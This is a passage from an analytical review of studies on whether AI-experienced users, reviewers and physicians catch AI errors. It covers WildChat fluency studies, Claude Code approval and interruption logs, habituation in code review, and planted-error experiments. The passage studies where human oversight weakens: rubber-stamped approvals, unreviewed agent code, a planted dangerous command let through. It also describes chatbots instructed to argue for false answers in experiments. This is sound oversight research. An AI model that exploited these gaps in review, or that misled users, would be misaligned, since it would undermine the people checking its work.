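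For complexity, $e^{-0.463}$ is about 0.63, so each extra point lowers the odds that a failure is visible by 37%. This favours the missed-error account. At a given level of fluency, users are less likely to react openly to failures on harder tasks, as one would expect if people give AI work they can't judge. Another possible explanation is that long answers to complex requests give annotators more small flaws to find, some of which may not matter to the user.

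In this model, three steps in fluency multiply the odds that a failure is visible by about 8, and 1.6 extra points of complexity multiply them by about 0.48. Together, they multiply the odds by a little under 4, so fluent users' harder tasks remove about half of their advantage in the odds.

Conversation length is harder to interpret. The odds that a failure is visible rise by about 14% with each extra turn. Longer conversations give users more chances to react, but a user who objects also makes the conversation longer. Controlling for the number of turns therefore means adjusting for something the objection helped cause. It would be better to analyze only failures after which the user wrote another message.

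### The same message counts twice

The main problem with the fluency study is the circularity mentioned earlier, because a single objection can both raise the user's fluency grade and make the failure visible. If the user instead says thanks and leaves, the rater may record passive acceptance, and the failure is invisible. The study's measures therefore guarantee some association between fluency and visibility.

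An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 300 equally skilled users each meet one failure, and each has a one-in-three chance of objecting, so 100 object. A rater then grades 60% of the conversations with an objection as fluent, and 10% of those without one. This produces 80 "fluent" conversations, in which 75% of the failures are visible, and 220 "unfluent" ones, in which 18% are. The gap is larger than the one between 59% and 12% in WildChat, although the users in the example are identical.

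Part of the gap in WildChat may still be real, because a user can earn a high fluency grade without objecting, for example by giving context or examples. The fluency grade also predicts visibility in the regression when the number of fluent behaviours is held constant. But that adjustment treats all fluent behaviours alike, so three objections count the same as three helpful examples. The grade could therefore still reflect the objections.

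Researchers could test this with the same data. They could have the model grade only the messages before the first failure, then check whether the user reacted to that failure. Alternatively, they could take the grade from a different conversation by the same person. Zhao and colleagues released an encrypted form of each internet address, which they note researchers could use to link a user's conversations. The links would be imperfect because people share and change addresses, but a user's objection in one conversation could no longer raise the grade used to predict visibility in that same conversation.

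This objection applies less to the complexity result, because a task can count as hard without the user accepting bad answers. That result still depends on a model's judgement of the full transcript.

### Fluency, experience and subject knowledge

Potts and Sudhof say that invisible failures become less common as users gain experience with AI. They compared different conversations and didn't follow anyone over time, so their data can't show this. High-fluency users may have learned to question AI through long use, or may have done so from the start.

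Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual users over time, with up to six months of Copilot conversations per user from 2024. Heavy users wrote more complex messages than light users and seemed to complete more of their tasks, but people who became heavy users already behaved differently early on. Over time, individuals' messages became 6–10% more complex and their task completion rose by 0–2%. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy use isn't the same as fluency, and poor agreement between human raters suggests that the measure of completion was unreliable. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that fluent users became fluent mainly through practice.

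Stable habits also help Potts and Sudhof in one respect, because they make a grade from a single conversation more likely to reflect how the person generally uses AI.

Subject knowledge could also explain the results, but Potts and Sudhof didn't measure it. A professional programmer who asks for code may refine the request, correct the AI and notice a bug because she knows programming. Sonnet would grade her as fluent with AI even if this was her first conversation with a chatbot. The regression allows for differences between domains, but a professional programmer and a beginner who both ask for code are in the same domain.

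Software development was the only common domain in the first study with a markedly high association with visible failures. Potts and Sudhof suggest that this is because code is easy to verify and many of the people who ask for it are experts. A beginner can see that a program crashes and paste the error message into the chat, but it may take an expert to see that a working program stores passwords insecurely. The transcripts don't show how much of the effect comes from subject knowledge and how much from error messages.

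### Failures that nobody found

If neither the user nor the annotating models noticed an error, it isn't in the data and the conversation counts as a success. This could bias the comparison between fluency levels in either direction.

Fluent users bring harder tasks, and a model reading a transcript is probably more likely to miss a subtle flaw in a statistical analysis than a wrong capital city. That would hide more failures in the fluent group. But fluent users also help the annotating models by pointing out errors. When a user writes that a figure is wrong, the models have a reason to check it, and the complaint is itself a sign of failure. The same wrong figure in a passive user's conversation might go unnoticed, which would hide more failures in the least fluent group.

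Even a small bias of the second kind could change the result. In the table above, 76 of every 100 minimal-fluency conversations have no known failure. If the annotators overlooked a failure in only 7% of those, and overlooked none in the fluent group, both groups would have the same number of conversations with an unanswered failure. The opposite bias would widen the difference. A study with planted errors avoids this problem.

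Potts and Sudhof also have a commercial interest in the subject. Both are affiliated with Bigspin AI, whose *llms.txt* (2026), a description of the company written for AI systems to read, advertises a product that detects "conversation failures that standard monitoring misses". TWiT's *Can Your AI Be Failing Silently*, an article about an interview with Potts, says that the company uses annotating models to find such failures. A high rate of invisible failures is good for that business. However, Potts and Sudhof have released their code and data, so anyone who suspects that their definition of failure is too broad can apply a narrower one to the same conversations.

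### Would newer models change the picture?

The models in the fluency study range from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini, and current models make fewer of the mistakes that were common in those conversations. Successive versions of Potts and Sudhof's first study differ in how they address whether such failures would persist with better models. For the earlier version, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether the problems in each failed conversation would persist with a much more capable model. Opus judged that they probably or definitely would in 94% of the conversations. It based this mainly on how the AI had behaved, such as answering when it should have asked what the user meant. That behaviour appeared in 79% of the failed conversations.

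For the later version, three newer models wrote replacement answers to WildChat requests, and the results were annotated. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The samples differed, but the drop is hard to reconcile with Opus's prediction that nearly all the problems would persist. Either the newer models had improved at more than recalling facts, or the prediction was too pessimistic about Opus's successors and competitors.

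Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This is very little evidence about users, because no user ever saw the new answers. Users who complained in 2023 were responding to the old answers, so even an obvious failure in a new answer had almost no way to become visible.

When there are fewer errors to catch, fluent users might check less or ask for even harder work, as the missed-error account predicts. Testing this requires conversations in which people react to the newer models' own answers, preferably with a record of how long each person has used AI.

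## How checking changes with experience in usage logs and code review

Usage logs let AI companies compare new and long-standing users across a very large number of conversations. Code review on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and check one another's changes, leaves a similar record, so researchers can compare how a reviewer treated the first and fiftieth changes they received from an AI agent. But nobody planted errors in the AI output, so these records show what people did with it much better than whether it was right.

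### Refining a request and checking the answer

For the *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for 11 signs of AI fluency in users' behaviour across 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of the conversations, the user refined the work over several turns instead of accepting the first answer and moving on. Users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in those conversations as in the others, and pointed out missing context 4 times as often.

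This fits the pushback account, in which engaged users also challenge the AI, but conversation length may explain part of the difference. The classifier records only whether a behaviour appears at least once, so long conversations have more chances to include it. If every message had a 3% chance of questioning the reasoning, 9% of three-message conversations would contain such a question, compared with 46% of twenty-message ones. That is about a fivefold difference, even though the users have identical habits. Questioning and refining also overlap, since a user who questions an answer and gets a better one has done both.

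Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool, in 12.3% of the conversations. In these conversations, refining and checking no longer went together.

| What the user did | Difference in conversations with an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
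| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

People who asked for an artifact worked harder to get what they wanted but, as far as the chats show, did less to check whether it was right. This is a problem for any study that treats refinement as a sign of oversight.

Anthropic gives three possible explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished, which is the polish mechanism from the missed-error account. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a page layout. Or users may check the artifact outside the chat, in which case they may not be checking less.

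The published differences combine code and documents. Separating the two would help to choose between these explanations, because users can test a script by running it but can't test a market analysis that way. If users question code less than ordinary answers but question documents just as much, they are probably testing the code elsewhere. If they question both less, polish is the more likely explanation.

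The Index doesn't sort users by experience. In February 2026, Anthropic announced it would compare the fluency of new and experienced users. Its *Economic Index* report the next month compared users by tenure, but measured how often their conversations succeeded, not how often they checked facts or questioned an answer.

### Long-standing users succeed more often

In a sample from one week of February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The longer-term users might have asked for easier things, so Anthropic also compared users within narrowly defined tasks, such as valuing a particular company, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

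Long-standing users also refined their work with Claude more and were much less likely to hand over a whole task. Anthropic acknowledges that this goes against its suggestion a year earlier that experienced users might automate more. The result fits the pushback account's premise that experienced users stay engaged, but the artifact results show that engagement doesn't guarantee checking.

People who gave up on Claude are missing from the data, and that alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose that half of new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 50%, for an average of 65%. If four-fifths of the first group but only two-fifths of the second are still using Claude six months later, the remaining users will average 70%, a 5-point rise even though no individual has improved. Comparing users within the same task doesn't remove this effect, since the more successful users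 may be better at every task.

The measure of success is a bigger problem for the question of oversight. Claude decided from the transcript whether each conversation had succeeded, so conversations with unnoticed errors count as successes, as they do in the WildChat studies. This can make less watchful users look more successful. Suppose half of all conversations contain an error, and Claude notices only the errors users complain about. If newcomers complain about 30% of the errors and long-standing users about 20%, Claude will rate 85% of newcomers' conversations and 90% of long-standing users' conversations as successful.

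If long-standing users instead complain more, the bias goes the other way and their true advantage is larger than 4 points. The success rates therefore fit both accounts of the skilled user.

The evidence is stronger for one part of the missed-error account, the idea that experienced users take on harder work. In Anthropic's data, the schooling needed to understand a user's prompt rose by almost one year for each year since sign-up, and personal use fell from 44% of conversations among the newest users to 38% among people who had joined a year earlier. But if early adopters were more technical from the start, they may also know enough to judge the answers they get on harder work, which would weaken the argument that such work leads them to miss more errors.

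### More freedom and more interruptions in Claude Code

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, stopping it while it was working in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

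Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic sees as a sign of active monitoring. On this reading, people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

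The most experienced users in this study are an unusual group. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to give the agent more freedom from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet.

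The rise in interruptions may partly follow from the rise in auto-approve. A user who has to approve every command can refuse one without interrupting anything, but has to interrupt an agent that doesn't ask. A rough calculation shows how far this explanation goes. Let $m$ be the interruption rate with manual approval and $a$ the rate with auto-approve, and treat shares of sessions as shares of turns. If neither rate changes with experience, then

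$$0.8m + 0.2a = 5\%, \qquad 0.6m + 0.4a = 9\%$$

The change of setting would explain the whole increase in interruptions only if users interrupted 21 times as often under auto-approve ($a = 21\%$) as under manual approval ($m = 1\%$). That gap seems too large, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within at least one of the two settings. They might be watching more closely, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may also be attempting harder tasks that need more human input.

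The reasons for interrupting also weaken the interpretation that interruptions show active monitoring. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, and only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. Even the 32% includes both users who had caught a mistake and users who had forgotten to mention something.

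If that share is the same at every level of experience, interruptions for context or corrections rise from 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. But the published breakdown combines all users, so the increase could come mostly from corrections or mostly from impatience.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data less favourably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". This understates the change, since the interruption rate nearly doubled, much as the auto-approve rate did. But experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the logs can't show whether they were reading along during those turns.

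Many users may not have been approving actions carefully in the first place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the company suspects that many do so by reflex. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. But *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that most testers in an Anthropic experiment also let a planted dangerous command through.

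If manual approval was already a formality for many people, experienced users gave up less oversight than the rise in auto-approve suggests. Future logs will be less useful for studying this because Anthropic has made auto mode, in which a separate classifier screens Claude's actions, the default on several plans. Running the agent without manual approval therefore no longer indicates that a user is experienced.

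Two other results from the autonomy study point towards less human involvement. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude may have needed less help, the staff may have checked less, or both. Across agents built by Anthropic's customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with only 67% on the most complex. One reason is that approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical, but people are still less involved in the tasks where mistakes may be hardest to spot.

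### How often programmers push back

Interruptions are a small part of how users respond to an agent's mistakes, since users can also wait until it finishes and then complain. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. A language model labelled messages in each conversation as pushback if the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

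In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted 4.5% of turns, doing one or the other about half the time. This does not show that they speak up more than WildChat users, most of whom let failures pass without comment, because the WildChat rate is a share of failures. The SWE-chat rate is a share of prompts and also counts users who supply a detail they had left out.

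Pushback also varies with the kind of work. One of the two topics with the most pushback, at 74%, was work on the visible part of an app or website, where a misplaced button is easy to see. The other was debugging the metadata of version-control systems, which keep track of changes to code. Users also seem to check plans. In 14.7% of the cases where a user interrupted Claude, its last action was to present a finished plan, although such actions make up only 0.1% of all agent actions. Stopping an agent at that point wastes little work, because it hasn't changed any code yet.

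These programmers aren't typical users, since they were early adopters of a logging tool from the company Entire. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own code repository. The dataset also excludes sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely. Baumann and colleagues expect this to make agents look more successful than they are. The exclusion could also raise or lower the measured pushback rate, since some people give up after pushing back repeatedly and others after one bad answer.

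SWE-chat doesn't compare new and experienced users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by the user's apparent expertise in the task, which is closer to subject knowledge than to tenure. It counts an accountant who can't program but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce as an expert, and a senior engineer asking a first question about a new programming language as a beginner.

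The comparison allowed for differences in the type and estimated value of the work, among other things. A session counted as a "verified success" if Claude classified it as successful and also found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the verified success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

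These results suggest that subject knowledge helps people recover after something goes wrong. But Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. A successful correction by the user therefore raises both the expertise rating and the chance of a good outcome, much as one objection counted twice in the WildChat fluency study.

Experts also get more output to check. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. An expert who reads the same number of words per prompt as a novice therefore reads a much smaller share of what Claude wrote.

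### Reviewers who have seen more of the agents' code

Programmers and AI agents usually submit changes to a shared program as pull requests. Another person reads each request, comments on particular lines, and approves it or asks for changes. Reviewers are closer to appointed overseers than chatbot users are, because their task is to find faults.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. This is close to the comparison needed to test the two accounts, because it tracks the same people as they gain experience with agents' code, and their knowledge of programming probably changed little in that time.

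Reviewers became more approving with experience. When Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose 14.5 points, from 27.9% in the earliest group to 42.4% in the latest. Between each reviewer's early and late periods, it rose 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The first rise is larger because it compares only the two ends of the range, so the second is a better guide to how much a typical reviewer changed. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

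Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest groups, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. Yu and colleagues also give those two percentages for the early and late periods, but averaging their ten groups within each half suggests a smaller fall, from about 9% to 7%.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from good experiences that agents deserve more trust, they may have approved more because their workloads grew, or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as thoroughly. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments.

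However, the number of comments depends on how many faults there are as well as how hard the reviewer looks. If the agents' code had improved, a careful reviewer would also have approved more of it and made fewer comments. The agents' developers updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, so the fall in comments could be due to habituation, justified trust, or both.

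Comparison with human-written code helps rule out a general drop in reviewers' standards. In the same repositories, approval of agents' pull requests rose from 31% in January to 42% in July, while approval of human-written ones fell from 38% in January to 29% in June. The rise was specific to agents' pull requests, but it could reflect either laxer review of agents' code or better code from the agents.

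Yu and colleagues also tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the passage of time, and found that experience predicted approval while the date contributed little. This would count against the explanation that the agents got better, because agents improve over time regardless of a reviewer's experience. But each person's review count also rises over time, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are very hard to tell apart.

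Workload is another plausible explanation. The median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in a reviewer's early period to 13.5 hours in the late one. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, which suggests the reviewers had a backlog.

### More code than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much workload can change review without any change in trust. The study follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

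The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened to the number of reviews:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
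| With a substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| With human approval but no comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of substantive reviews rose by about two-thirds and the number of reviewers by half, so the average per person rose slightly. He and colleagues report that the median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers did about as much careful reviewing as before, but the amount of code grew much faster, and they approved most of the extra code without a comment. The number of changes that no human reviewed grew ninefold, although automated reviewers covered many of those.

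A study that looked only at comments per pull request would have found a steep decline at this company too, which makes it less certain that the GitHub data shows habituation. He and colleagues did find signs of extra attention to AI-written code. After the June announcement, it received about 9% more human comments than other code by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size.

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if thinner review had let much more bad code through. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The share of pull requests that the company merged was fairly stable, slipping from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence about quality because reviews had become more lenient.

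The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that reviewers still catch what they used to. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They tracked the company over time and didn't sort reviewers by experience with AI, so their results can't show whether the most experienced reviewers stopped commenting first.

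Two studies of open-source projects suggest that people choose which changes to leave unreviewed, and that these choices depend partly on who is choosing. Among projects that merge some changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 69% of agents' changes to tests got no review, compared with 41% of their changes to the structure of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. The projects seem to have reviewed riskier changes more often, but they left even agents' bug fixes unreviewed far more often than comparable work by people, for which the rates were only 8–14%.

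*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines repositories for AI research and development. A human other than the author typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. The review rate dropped below 30% among "fleet operators", who use agents heavily.

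Even before these heavy users had agents, people reviewed less of their code. In early 2024, about half of the fleet operators' pull requests got a human review, compared with roughly 80% of non-AI pull requests. In repositories that stayed active throughout, their rate later fell to a median of 40%, a drop of about 10 points. Most of the gap of 40 points or more between heavy users and everyone else at the end of the period comes from who the heavy users were and which projects they worked on, so comparing the groups only at that point would overstate the effect.

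### Errors that nobody reports

A revert rate, like a count of complaints, misses faults that nobody notices. Baumann and colleagues avoided this problem for one kind of error by running Semgrep, a program that scans code for known security weaknesses, on the files before and after each change. They could then count new weaknesses whether or not anyone had complained.

Programmers who left nearly all the code to the agent ("vibe coding") pushed back about as often as other users. But their changes introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and the agent both wrote code and 0.12 when the user wrote all of it. A high pushback rate is therefore poor evidence that a user is catching the errors that matter.

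The comparison is limited because scanners sometimes flag harmless code and people may choose vibe coding for prototypes where security matters less. It also doesn't account for users' experience with agents. Researchers could address the question directly by using the same method to scan code from the same people's tenth and five-hundredth sessions, allowing for the type of project and the model. This would count missed errors without depending on users' willingness to complain.

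No such scanner exists for most of what people ask an AI to do, such as summarising a contract or explaining a test result. Logs of that work can show, at very large scale, that experienced users give an agent more freedom or that reviewers write fewer comments, but not how many errors everyone missed.

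## Experiments on whether AI experience or training helps people catch errors

Experiments with planted errors let researchers count the mistakes people miss, which most transcripts and logs do not. Researchers can also record how often people reject correct output, to distinguish better judgement from suspicion. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted false information that resembled natural AI mistakes, such as hallucinations and outdated facts, and controlled its content and placement. Users who relied too much on the AI often went back to its answers during the task, which is another reason not to treat engagement as a sign of checking.

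Planted errors have drawbacks too. In several of the experiments below, about half of the AI's advice is wrong, a far higher error rate than most people are used to. Participants who notice this may become more careful than they would be at work. Participants may also care less than they would at work, since nothing bad happens if they accept a wrong answer.

Few experiments vary how much experience people have with AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments. Several of them varied the AI's advice instead, for example by adding an explanation or making the AI sound less certain. The closest substitutes are experiments that train people, let them practise for a few rounds, or record how familiar they already are with AI.

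### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for half of the physicians, and for the other half put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

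Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the unmodified recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with the unmodified recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

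These averages cover all six cases, including the three without errors. If the cases were equally hard and the errors affected only the cases they were in, first-choice accuracy fell by about twice as much in the three cases with errors, or roughly 29 to 37 points. The physicians would still have been right in more than half of those cases. But they may not have caught more than half of the errors, because consulting ChatGPT was voluntary and some physicians may have been right without reading the wrong recommendation.

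The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, or might have done as well as the trained ones. The same research group's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It tested a way to prompt physicians to be more careful, and all 72 participants were AI-trained.

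The main results also don't show whether physicians who had used language models more were better at resisting the errors. Only 22 physicians had access to the flawed advice, so splitting them by experience would leave about 11 in each group, and one or two careless people could decide the result. The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover only 44. Losing six people could affect the results of a trial this small.

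### More suspicion or better judgement

Puppart and Aru (2025) tested training in a small experiment, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school seniors to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT, which served as the comparison, or a longer text that also explained how it works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles from a competition for 7th and 8th graders, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's recommendation. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

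The errors were ChatGPT's own, and some took little maths to notice. In one puzzle, four people are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, but ChatGPT's solution at one point gave someone's age as 6. Of the 36 students, 21 accepted its answer.

The trained students accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations and the untrained students accepted 55.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trained students rejected 36.8% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1% for the untrained students, a statistically significant difference. Overall, the untrained students made the right decision 62.5% of the time and the trained students 57%. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

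Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong recommendations, which Puppart and Aru interpret as evidence that fast thinking leads to over-reliance. However, students who took longer over the correct recommendations also rejected more of them. Slower students may have been more inclined to reject ChatGPT's recommendations whether or not they were correct.

When students rejected a wrong recommendation, they usually still chose a wrong answer. They had four other answers to choose from, one of which was correct, and picked it 22 times out of 69 (32%), only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

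The study had too few students to rule out a useful effect. The 7-point difference in how often students accepted wrong advice has a margin of error of about 20 points. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments where short texts helped, including one by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection.

A longer lesson had more promising results with younger pupils. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practised judging answers and revising prompts. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 untrained pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

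| What participants rejected | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (Puppart and Aru) | 44% | 51% |
| Correct recommendations (Puppart and Aru) | 19% | 37% |
| Poor prompts (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*) | 33% | 49% |
| Good prompts (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*) | 21% | 26% |

The workshop pupils rejected many more of the poor prompts than the untrained pupils did, but only slightly more of the good ones, which looks like better judgement and not just suspicion. Their sensitivity to the difference between good and poor prompts was 0.53, against 0.28 for the untrained pupils, but this gap wasn't statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that they handled the answers better. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct depended more on the quality of the prompt, as they should have. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked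 a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9% for the untrained pupils.

This supports the claim, from the pushback account, that people can learn to stay engaged. But the pupils mainly had to notice that a request was incomplete, which is easier than spotting a confident false statement, and the workshop didn't teach them to check facts against other sources. Classes attended according to the school's timetable, so the trained pupils may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Among those tested, the trained group's final answers scored only about one point higher out of 20.

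Telling people to be sceptical seems to help even less than a short lesson. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary by the German research centre TRR 318 of work by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, describes two image-classification experiments in which the AI's advice got worse over the session. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

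Changing the interface can also shift how often people follow an AI without improving their judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time with one version of an interface and 77.4% with another. But with the second version, they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8%).

### Learning from an AI's track record

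People can learn that AI makes mistakes from a lesson or by discovering the mistakes themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) created a very short version of the second experience. Students answered 30 questions about topics such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

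In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% of students whose AI had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 80% of those whose AI had been right half the time and 61% of those whose AI had always been wrong. The last figure is high partly because each student had been unsure about the final question. In the fourth conversation, about a question the student had felt confident about, the always-wrong AI persuaded only 35% of the students it disagreed with.

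Students learned which AIs to trust only if they got this feedback. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues report persuasion rates with feedback of 67% for AIs with a good record and 21% for those with a bad one. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference.

This supports the earlier point that practice teaches people only about the failures they discover. But five conversations are much less practice than two years of use, and people get some feedback in ordinary life.

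The results also complicate the idea that trust grows as people see an AI perform well. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance tended to be high from the start and to fall only when people saw evidence of errors. In the first experiment, though, the share of students persuaded by the always-right AI rose from 80% to 95% over four conversations. The missed-error account depends on some growth in trust, but people who trust AI almost fully on the first day have little room to trust it more.

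The students learned mainly about the AI, and much less about how to judge its arguments. On the last question of the first experiment, they adopted 82% of the false answers and 76% of the true ones. They were right 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% of the time afterwards.

A user who learns that an AI is always wrong can ignore it or do the opposite, but a user of a chatbot that is usually right has to judge each answer separately. The half-right AI comes closest to such a chatbot. Students who used it adopted about 87% of its true answers and 71% of its false ones, which suggests they could partly tell them apart. But that group had only 44 students, and Jones and colleagues urge caution about these comparisons.

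People also seem to respond more to the number of AI errors than to the difficulty of the tasks where they occur. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI tool would succeed at drawing diagrams and later bid money to use it. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy tasks did not lower bids detectably more than errors on hard tasks. People used the tool less when it failed more, but this doesn't show that they knew which results to check.

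### Trust and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their three experiments, a total of 1,372 people answered questions from an adapted test of whether people think past their first intuition. Some could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

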